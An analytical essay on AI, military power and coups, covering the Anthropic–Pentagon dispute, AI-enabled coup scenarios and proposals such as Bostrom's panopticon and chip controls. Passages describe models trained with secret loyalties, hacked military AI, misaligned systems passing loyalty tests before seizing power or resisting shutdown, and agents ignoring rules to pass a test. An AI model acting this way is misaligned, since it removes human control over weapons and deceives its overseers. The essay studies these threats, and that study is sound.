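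On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

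Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments that relied on them six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Applied literally, that ban could have put the company out of business, because it runs its models on computers rented from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of them defence contractors. But the formal notices in March covered only defence work. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified use on the same day as the ban.

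### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system. She found that Anthropic was not an adversary and that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. She also pointed out that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a new contract on March 4, a day after the designation, saying "we are very close here".

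The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the second law is broader because it covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to target an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

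Henderson seems to understand Congress's intent better, though the majority's reading of the statute's words also seems defensible. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. It argues that the ruling could extend a law against hostile foreigners to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government urged the court to refuse on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk because of its terms of service.

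The exclusion stands for now, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Thompson's argument

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks the legal questions are secondary to the question of power. He makes a five-step argument in *Anthropic and Alignment*, which he published just after the February deadline.

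1. Rules bind only those whom somebody can force to obey.
2. A few weapons change who can be forced. The United States could bomb Iran, but it cannot safely bomb North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
3. AI may come to matter as much as nuclear weapons, or more.
4. A company that makes such AI and keeps the final say over its use therefore has a power base independent of the state.
5. No state will tolerate one.

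Thompson concludes that Anthropic must either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei. He doesn't want the company destroyed. He grants that current AI models are nowhere near rivalling the American military, but his claim is about where AI is heading.

The idea that rules depend on force comes from relations between countries, where there is no world police, and it fits badly inside a country with working courts. Lin ruled against the government, and in November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a share listing. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, calls it the largest ever. Investors evidently did not expect the state to destroy the company.

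Thompson bases the comparison with nuclear weapons on Amodei's remark that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The remark was about chip exports and doesn't show that AI is a weapon of the same kind. But it is fair to use the comparison against Amodei, since anyone who expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" can hardly object to it.

The argument's weakest step is from making powerful AI to holding an independent power base. Anthropic wanted limits on what the army did with one product, not control of the army, and it repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. Michael complained more specifically that Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them for permission whenever it needed an exception. That would be a bad way to run a war, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over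 operations beyond its usage rules.

Thompson also thinks that AI will spread whatever anyone does, that the best defence against it is more AI, and that open-weight models are therefore safer. This is hard to reconcile with the nuclear comparison, since few people think that making nuclear weapons freely available would make the world safer. He can hold both views if he thinks no AI company can keep its lead for long, but then no company would keep an independent power base for long either.

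History supports Thompson's view of what states will tolerate. European kings spent centuries breaking up the private armies of their great lords. But governments can do more than surrender to a powerful company or destroy it. The United States pays private companies to build its nuclear submarines and run its weapons laboratories, but keeps the warheads itself.

### Smith and Luckey

The economist Noah Smith is a friend of Amodei's and dislikes Hegseth's methods, but he thinks Thompson's argument "has to carry the day". He argues in Noahpinion that if one company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, its chief executive becomes "the Emperor of Earth", and that if several companies do, the world gets a handful of warlords and governments become irrelevant. He thinks the companies can only try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to its monopoly on force, and he recommends submitting.

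Smith's conclusion depends on a superintelligence being overwhelmingly powerful and perfectly obedient. Ownership of the company matters much less if the AI doesn't obey its maker. If several companies and governments have similarly powerful systems, ordinary regulation might be enough. Smith is right, however, that a government needs to act before a company can overpower it.

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril and has a commercial interest in AI weapons, makes a democratic argument by asking whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He adds that contract limits sound simple but are hard to apply, because it is hard to say what counts as autonomous or whether a fleet parked off a hostile coast is defensive. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the related point that a supplier who can withhold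 a critical technology creates a risk in wartime, even if the supplier means no harm.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms, and for Congress, not a company, to write the rules on autonomous weapons. They are weaker on surveillance, because "any lawful use" leaves the limits to laws that Amodei says are out of date, and the people being watched would be the voters whom Luckey wants in charge. Thompson is also worried about surveillance. He says that many of the old safeguards were just the effort it took, which AI removes, and that the remedy is new laws.

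### Refusing to sell

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, agrees that private firms probably shouldn't set military policy through contracts. But two administrations had signed these terms, and he argues that the sensible response was to cancel the contract and explain why. In his view, by threatening to ruin the company instead, the government told every firm to do business on its terms or not at all. Ball thinks this undermines private property, and that anyone who deals with the government will now have to fear the same treatment.

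Ball and Thompson could both be right, since Thompson predicts what states will do and Ball judges what this government did. Ball's account also counts against the idea that Anthropic was a rival power, because a government that can threaten a company's existence over two contract clauses has considerable power over it.

A refusal to sell is not a use of force either. A printer who won't make army recruitment posters doesn't break the state's monopoly on violence, and the army can go to another printer. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. Refusing gives a seller power only when the buyer has no other supplier. Elon Musk's Starlink satellite network is a better example of this than Claude. One of Smith's readers described Musk as "selectively permitting" others to use it in a way that amounted to conducting foreign policy.

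Trump allowed six months for the changeover, which roughly indicates how dependent the government already was on Anthropic. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A six-month changeover is manageable in peacetime, but if one company's AI were far ahead of the rest and the army's defences relied on it, the government might not be able to manage without it for even a few days.

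Thompson's argument, if it works, also applies to every company with comparable models. Google and OpenAI would have the same power base as Anthropic, and a firm that accepts any lawful use of its models today could change its mind when they matter more. Thompson could reply that only Anthropic has openly claimed independence, but then the government would be acting on the company's attitude, which is close to what Lin found unlawful. In the case before her, the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The argument therefore supports a law that binds all the leading developers better than it supports punishing one of them.

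### What a company has instead of an army

The East India Company could ignore London because it had its own soldiers and was half a year away by ship. Anthropic has neither soldiers nor territory. It depends on the American state for its property rights, and it gets its electricity and chips from firms the state can regulate. In November it raised less than a tenth of what the United States spends on its military in a year, and it couldn't legally spend that money on an army.

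Anthropic also cannot shut down the army's AI, change it or see what users ask once it has delivered the model to the government's systems. The government had claimed otherwise but later dropped the claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

An AI company decides during training what its model will refuse to do. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the government's disease control agency until Anthropic fixed the problem. A dishonest company might go further and train a model to be secretly loyal to it, which is one way its leaders could try to seize the state from inside. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, but tests can't fully predict how a model will behave afterwards. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do such a thing, and any supplier's model carries the same risk.

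If AI companies have a means of force that states lack, it is most likely hacking. Anthropic announced its Mythos AI in April and judged it too good at finding security flaws for general release. It had found thousands, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*.

The most quoted evidence about Mythos is a remark attributed to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the military's Cyber Command. The public knows of the remark only through Senator Mark Warner, who said at a hearing on June 11 that Rudd had told him the model had got into nearly all of "our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. *The Economist* quoted Warner accurately, but social media users turned his words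 into a story that AI had hacked the NSA, as Straight Arrow News explains in *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

The reported breach took place during an authorised test. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*, the testers had paired Mythos with other tools. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model had merely found vulnerabilities within hours, as TechRadar reports in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*. Finding a weakness is easier than exploiting it, and an outsider would first have to get into the network. No government agency has confirmed that Mythos breached almost all of the NSA's classified systems.

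Even the weaker version is serious, but the government can use the same model. The NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers on site to adapt it, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. The ban didn't cover that work. A company has its newest model before any customer does, so a very large jump in ability could briefly let it break through defences that its government couldn't repair in time. That would be a powerful means of blackmail, but it wouldn't be mass violence in itself, because hacking rarely kills. Everyone at the company would also still be within reach of the police.

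### How the government has responded

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so with 90 minutes' notice it cut off everyone. TechSpot describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model.

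The official reason for the ban was a way around Fable 5's safety filters, reported by Amazon, which is both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor. Anthropic said that the weakness was narrow and that the same standard would stop every company from releasing new models, but it complied. The ban cannot have lasted long, because Anthropic was adjusting Fable 5's filters for its customers again by August. Still, the episode is better evidence of who had more power than anything said about Mythos. The limits also hurt the state, because parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

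Other measures have relied on the companies' consent. President Trump signed an order for voluntary safety testing of new models, whereas Warner, quoting Rudd, had argued for compulsory testing before release. In September the president and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which was also voluntary. In December the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The White House was thus treating Anthropic as a partner while another part of the government still called it a security risk.

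Some people expect governments to nationalise AI companies, because consent is a weak basis for controlling a company that might one day be able to refuse. Alex Karp, chief executive of the military software firm Palantir, warned that this would happen if Silicon Valley both took people's office jobs and let down the army. Smith thinks any state will try to take control of the most advanced AI once it looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. In its dispute with Anthropic, the closest the government came to nationalisation was Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have forced the company to supply Claude but left its owners in place.

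Nationalisation would give the government control of a company's newest models, but not of foreign developers or of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. It would also give whoever runs the government the power that Smith doesn't want Amodei to have.

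## What changes when machines replace soldiers and police

A government that took over an AI company would still need people to carry out its orders. To crush a protest or close a parliament, a ruler needs officers to pass on the command, drivers to move the troops, and thousands of people prepared to use force against their fellow citizens. Any of them can refuse, stall or go home, and this limits all rulers, including dictators. Machines that did the same jobs might remove that limit.

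### Leipzig and Moscow

In October 1989 East Germany's communist government decided to end the weekly protests in Leipzig and openly threatened to use firearms. At least 70,000 people marched on October 9 anyway, and 8,000 members of the security forces were waiting, according to *October 9, 1989*, an account by the Leipzig museum Runde Ecke. The police chief suggested retreating. Nobody could reach the country's leader, Erich Honecker, by phone, so the acting secretary of the local party cancelled the order on his own authority, according to the museum. The forces withdrew at 6.35 p.m. Protests then spread across the country, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

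In Moscow in August 1991, senior Soviet officials seized power to save the Soviet Union. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, resisted from the Russian parliament building. Desk Russie's *Thirty Years Since the August Coup* (2021) reports that nobody doubted the KGB's elite Alpha unit could take the building within half an hour. But about 100,000 people had gathered around it, and members of the unit, fearing a worse massacre than Tiananmen Square, told their commander that they would not take part in an assault. After three civilians died in a clash with troops elsewhere in the city, the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, pulled the army out.

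Writers disagree about how much open disobedience there was. Siegelbaum, in *The August Coup*, says that soldiers and elite KGB units refused to fire on or disperse the demonstrators. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), an American military study from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, found no mutiny, reporting that nearly all the top commanders obeyed orders to send in troops and few soldiers changed sides. According to The Moscow Times (2011), Pavel Grachev, who led the paratroops, later claimed that he and his deputies had refused an order to arrest Yeltsin. But he had helped to plan the coup, and he testified that he kept his doubts about storming the White House to himself. The American study seems more reliable on the generals, because everyone involved in a failed coup has reasons to remember resisting it.

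The less heroic version of events still supports the argument. Commanders were willing to deploy troops but not to use them against a crowd. The crowds in both cities deterred an attack because people would have had to do the shooting and then live with having done it.

### How often soldiers refuse

Soldiers often refuse to attack protesters, but protesters can't count on it. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, identified 40 cases between 1946 and 2014 in which a dictator faced mostly peaceful mass protests that the police could not contain. The army used large-scale violence in 19 of them, withdrew its loyalty in 15 and staged a coup in six. In their data, 12 of the 15 countries where the army withdrew its loyalty were democracies five years later, compared with 5 of the 19 where it attacked the protesters. The ruler still fell in 12 of the 19 cases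 of large-scale violence, usually because of pressure from within his own regime.

Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Among the nonviolent campaigns, the odds of success were about 46 times higher when security forces defected on a large scale. At that ratio, a campaign with a one-in-five chance of success without such defections would have a better than nine-in-ten chance with them. The estimate rests on only 94 campaigns, and Stephan and Chenoweth say that their data can't establish cause. Soldiers may abandon a government because it is already falling. About half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without such defections.

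Soldiers and police who refuse orders usually do so without changing sides. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) found in *Disaggregating Defection* that nonviolent campaigns make them more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, whereas desertion and side-switching are more common in violent campaigns. Shirking is hard for a ruler to punish, because a soldier who arrives late or fails to find the right address may just be incompetent. If a robot did the same, engineers would treat it as faulty and fix it.

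Some rulers already try to make their forces personally loyal to them. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* argues that security forces under a dictator's personal control are more likely to repress protests, and that uprisings against such dictators are less likely to lead to democracy. An AI force built to obey one leader would be the extreme case of this personal control.

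### Security forces with few people in them

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which human security forces limit a government's power over its people. The government can't badly mistreat soldiers and police, or the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and police can also refuse a particular order, alone or as a unit. Automated forces would weaken both limits. AI surveillance would also weaken protest, which has always been people's last resort, if the state could break up a movement before large crowds gathered.

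A ruler wouldn't have to replace everyone. Suppose one in twenty of the 8,000 at Leipzig would have fired on the crowd. Those 400 alone would have been a much weaker force, but if each could direct 20 armed machines, they would match the original force and the government wouldn't need the other 7,600. The example is hypothetical, but it suggests that the danger begins well before full automation, once a ruler needs so few people that all of them can be loyalists.

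### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, who thinks extreme concentration of power is much more likely than gradual disempowerment, analyzed this danger with two colleagues in Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They describe three ways such AI would make a coup easier.

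The first is that a leader could have a workforce loyal to him alone. This could begin without anyone plotting it. In one of their scenarios, a country hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. The robots will then obey some illegal orders, possibly including an order to help with a coup.

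AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might tell the AI agents that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually to the systems the company sells to the army. Outside auditors might miss it if their own AI were much weaker than the company's. In April 2025, Davidson and his colleagues thought it would be very difficult to do this secretly to a prominent model, because it would take a lot of technical work. That protection has weakened since, because AI now writes most of the code at leading companies.

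Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest systems, as AI companies' staff already do in the months before a release. If one company's lead grew as large as Cotra fears, a president or chief executive could have millions of expert AI advisers that nobody else could consult.

These three dangers reinforce each other. An executive whose AI researchers openly obey him can use them to build secret loyalties into other AI systems, and a president with exclusive access to a highly capable AI adviser can ask it how to overcome the legislature's opposition to obedient robots.

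The report describes four ways to carry out a coup with military AI. Only the last could work if the state had not yet automated its own forces.

| Path to a coup | What the plotter needs | Main safeguard proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering military AI to seize power | AI that puts one person's orders above the law | Split command among several officers, and train AI to refuse illegal orders |
| Calling on a secret loyalty | AI from the plotter's company inside the armed forces | Buy from several independent AI developers, and audit their models |
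| Hacking military AI | Far better hacking AI than the defenders have, and weaknesses that many systems share | Use the best hacking AI to repair military systems first |
| Building a private robot army | Far better weapons research than anyone else, and automated factories | Government oversight of weapons research and of factories that could switch to making weapons |

A plotter would not need to control the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some plotters needed only a few battalions because they kept everyone else from intervening, often by convincing other officers that the coup had already won. The commanders in Moscow could see the crowd for themselves, but in one scenario that involves no robots, most of the army consults the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell every officer at once that the takeover is complete.

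The report also recommends that AI companies log how people use their strongest models, have several people review the code that trains them, and record a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that later tampering can be detected. It suggests that officials from all major parties should know what the strongest models can do. Davidson and his colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but think they are still worthwhile because many plotters act only when they get an easy chance. This is plausible for an executive who is gradually tempted to seize power, but less so for a president who has already decided to stay in power.

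### What Ukraine's robots show

In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had captured an enemy position using only unmanned machines. The brigade involved gave a less futuristic account, according to *Un misil de 2 millones de dólares para derribar un dron Shahed*, a report by the Spanish news outlet OKDIARIO. The capture had taken place the previous summer. After two infantry assaults failed, the brigade sent in four remotely controlled ground robots loaded with explosives, supported by small drones. The surviving Russians wrote their surrender on cardboard, and about twenty minutes later Ukrainian soldiers walked in and occupied the position.

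Ukraine has since used robots on a much larger scale, partly because it is short of soldiers, according to Livingstone (2026), *‘We don’t have infantry’*. By July its defence ministry had ordered more than 22,000 ground robots for the year, and in August ground robots carried out over 25,000 missions, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Most of the robots ordered are for transport and engineering rather than attack. But more than 150 units were using combat robots by March, and one robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days, according to Antena 3's *Pentru prima dată de la începutul războiului, Ucraina atacă Rusia cu roboți*. Ukraine aims to replace up to 30 percent of personnel in the most dangerous sectors with robots by the end of the year.

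So far, machines have mostly moved people out of danger instead of replacing them. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) describes robots that go in first and clear the way for infantry. In *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, the Australian military analyst Mick Ryan calls this the first generation of robotic ground combat, and most of its machines still need a person to operate them by radio. Even with an interceptor that automates 95 percent of the work of shooting down a drone, a person chooses the target and orders the attack. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that the robots advanced without soldiers in a recent assault and Russian drones defeated them.

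Protesters can rely on these limits less than armies can. A crowd has no drones and cannot jam a radio signal, so robots that fail against Russian troops might still clear a street. An operator miles away can still refuse, but has less to fear from the crowd than the Alpha unit did. But a coup also requires much work that today's robots do badly, such as searching offices, arresting particular people and guarding them for weeks. For the next few years a plotter would probably still need many human helpers, though fewer than before.

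### Whether AI could refuse an unlawful order

South Korea's crisis of December 2024 shows the kind of orders an AI system would have to judge. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) names officers who obstructed the operation. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring out the lawmakers but told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused three times to let military helicopters cross Seoul's airspace, because he got no clear answer about their purpose. His refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes, which gave enough lawmakers time to arrive and vote against martial law. At the military's counterintelligence command, all seven legal officers objected to seizing the election commission's servers.

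The declaration came from the elected commander-in-chief, and no court had ruled on it that night. An AI system would have had to decide a constitutional question within minutes, using whatever information the president's side chose to give it. Forethought acknowledges this problem and notes that militaries may be reluctant to trust AI with such judgements. It wrote in 2025 that existing military AI follows instructions and leaves legality to its human operators.

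Kim, however, wanted to know why the helicopters were coming, and his refusal did not depend on a view of the constitution. Engineers could build in similar rules, such as requiring a stated purpose for every flight and approval from several officers before any large operation starts. Davidson and his colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. A plotter would look for ways round these rules, for example by labelling protesters as foreign agents, but simple rules would at least be easier to test than a general instruction to obey the law.

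Whoever wrote these rules would gain power. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that armed forces will not accept rules written by a company. Rules that a president can rewrite alone offer no protection against that president. A legislature is probably the best body to write them, especially if changes need support from more than one party. But even good rules can disappear if an official with access to the model has it retrained, an option President Yoon did not have with Colonel Kim that evening.

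### Parliaments, courts and rival states

In *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea*, Delury (2025) credits the separation of powers with Yoon's defeat. Lawmakers impeached him, and in April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed him from office. But on the first night the lawmakers also needed the officers who stalled. Courts and parliaments have no armies, and their decisions take effect because people with weapons accept them. If machines that answered only to the president replaced those people, the president could ignore a court ruling.

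Rival branches of government have the most power over an automated force before it exists, when they can refuse to fund one with a dangerous command structure. Once it exists, the best remaining check inside the country may be other armed units, as long as they use AI from a different supplier or still rely on people. Parliaments therefore have a reason to automate the armed services at different speeds, though generals would object to the cost.

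Other countries are a weaker check. They can deter a dictator from attacking them but can seldom dislodge him. Stephan and Chenoweth found that international sanctions had no measurable effect on whether nonviolent campaigns succeeded. Rivalry between countries can also make a coup easier, because an army that fears falling behind will accept AI systems that nobody has properly tested. Davidson and his colleagues warn that the new rulers of a country with a large enough lead in AI could effectively take control of the rest of the world. This assumes they could overcome other countries' nuclear weapons, which is a much stronger assumption than a coup at home requires.

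### When the machines hold the force

Marriage argues in *AI warfare and power* that AI is changing the speed and nature of violence but leaving existing hierarchies of power largely in place. This fairly describes the present, when armed machines take orders. If they stopped obeying, the person at the top would lose power along with everyone else.

A coup could lead to this outcome. A plotter can check whether AI soldiers are loyal only by testing them, and a misaligned system might pass the tests. The plotter then dismisses the officers who might have refused to take part, and so loses the people who could have stepped in if the machines disobeyed. Forethought warns that a coup with misaligned AI might succeed for a while, until the AI systems seized power themselves. A legitimate government could end up in the same position if it automated its forces to keep up with a rival and then found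 that it couldn't correct them.

If AI systems controlled drones and missiles and ignored the government, people would have lost control of them and the state would have lost its monopoly on mass violence, because the systems would be neither states nor authorised by one. Losing control of the AI that ran banks or schools would not end that monopoly as long as people still commanded the weapons.

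To hold the force in this sense, AI systems would have to keep the weapons working without human help, disregard the people entitled to command them, and prevent anyone from switching them off. Armed robots are far from meeting the first condition because people still load, charge and repair them, and most also depend on a link that someone could cut. The second condition is less remote, since OpenAI's agents ignored clear rules for days in July 2026, though they were trying to pass a test, not to seize anything. Whether AI systems could meet the third depends on how they are designed. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but no comparable understanding covers drones.

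Safeguards against coups could make this danger worse. An AI system that judges for itself which orders to follow already controls some of the force, and its judgement may be bad. This risk is much smaller if the system can refuse only by doing nothing. A drone that stays on the ground when it receives conflicting orders leaves people to settle the dispute, whereas one that fights for the side it considers lawful takes that decision from them. Davidson and his colleagues also want autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that is hard-coded and doesn't rely on the AI's judgement. Generals will worry that an enemy could find and use the switch, and in wartime they would have a strong argument for removing it.

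## Whether guarding against private mass violence concentrates power

A remote off-switch on armed robots would protect people from their own government's machines, but an enemy might use it. Measures against private mass violence involve a similar trade-off on a larger scale. To stop small groups from killing thousands, governments might watch everyone more closely, decide who may use powerful AI, or guard the chips that run it. Control over that surveillance, access to AI, or the chips would also be useful to a coup plotter or a misaligned AI system.

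### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck.

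Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to build. In fact it needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too, and he could hardly have persuaded them to stay quiet without telling them why. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. Even in his optimistic version, the police constantly raid homes and execute people on the spot for owning the wrong materials.

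The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop a small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. An attack that killed five thousand people would break the state's monopoly on mass violence but fall far short of that threshold.

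Bostrom argues that if anyone could make a devastating weapon, persuading people not to use it would do little good. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers then prevents the devastation only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one, which has a chance of about 5 percent. He also rejects a halt to all invention because he thinks it would itself be a catastrophe.

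Nick Bostrom concludes that a general defence would need extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers review what it flags. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1 percent of world output in total. One state that refused to watch its citizens could endanger everyone, so some authority would have to be able to overrule it.

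Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and offers no overall judgement on surveillance, though people often read his argument as a recommendation. He grants that if a bad ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. In "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" on *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He adds that extreme cases are a poor basis for law. AI models' rising scores on virology tests go some way towards such a series, but the laboratory evidence so far shows only a small benefit to novices, so Hanson's doubt is weaker than it was but still reasonable.

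Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, objects that states may be unable to do the policing. If new technology gives private groups unprecedented means of attack, it also undermines states' ability to enforce the law, so a plan for more surveillance relies on weakening states. Torres sees only one plausible escape, a "supersingleton", a single world authority run by a friendly superintelligence.

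Unless people could dismiss the superintelligence, this remedy would protect them from private mass violence by giving up human control of the future. It also can't work until somebody solves the problem of misaligned AI, so Torres wants researchers to put that problem first. But the argument assumes too readily that states will be weak. AI may help a state watch crowds while leaving it exposed to small groups, so states could build the Panopticon and still fail to stop the attacks that justified it.

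### Few hands or many

If only a few organisations hold powerful AI, private attackers can't use it freely, but whoever captures one of those organisations gains far more power. Suppose, for illustration, that five organisations hold the strongest AI and that each has a 1 percent chance per year of trying to seize power with it. That averages one attempt every 20 years. If instead five million people hold it, and one in a million of them tries to kill thousands in any year, there are five attempts a year. The first arrangement isn't necessarily safer, because countries can usually recover from an attack that kills thousands but might never recover from a dictator with an obedient robot army.

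Spreading powerful AI makes a coup harder because the plotters' rivals have it too. How spreading it affects the risk of an AI takeover is less clear. Having more independent developers makes it less likely that every system has the same flaw, but it also adds computers on which a misaligned system could run unwatched.

People can use a model without possessing it, which removes part of the conflict. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) contrasts a future in which a few hold power with one in which many do, and OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls the second safer. But OpenAI keeps the weights of its strongest models private. Its customers can do more than they could before, and the company can filter their requests, but it can also cut them off. In June, Anthropic cut off every user of its two best models on a government order, with 90 minutes' notice.

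### Guarding chips and threatening rivals

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They propose combining limits on access with deterrence between states. Governments would treat advanced AI chips a little like weapons-grade uranium, tracking where they are and who buys them, and companies would protect the weights of dangerous models from theft. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project, first through spying and covert hacking and, in the extreme, by attacking its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction.

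The main objection to the deterrence half is that a state has to know what it is deterring. Radar can detect a missile launch, but AI research looks much like any other computing. Mitre's fifth problem was that governments may be wrong about a rival's progress, so they could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The limits on access have a different weakness, which is that nobody can recall open-weight models people have already downloaded.

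### Spreading defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather make attacks fail than decide who may have powerful tools. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. He cited Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped its people govern themselves.

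Bostrom supports a related principle of delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, it helps to have a vaccine before someone can create the disease it prevents. But he doesn't think this is enough if attack permanently keeps its advantage over defense, and biology may favor attackers for years. Someone also has to pay for air filters in millions of buildings before any attack has happened.

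Spreading defensive products is safer than spreading the AI that designs them, because nobody can turn an air filter into a weapon, while a model that is good at designing vaccines could also help someone design a virus. In addition to defence, Buterin suggested in a 2025 follow-up essay a last-resort way to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

### A ban backed by states

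In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that states should stop everyone from building superintelligence. His proposed treaty would gather the specialised chips used for large AI models into a limited number of data centres, where people could use them only under international supervision. He defends the plan by appealing to the state's monopoly on violence. When that monopoly works, he argues, force comes from a few sources whose rules people can learn, so they can avoid having it used against them.

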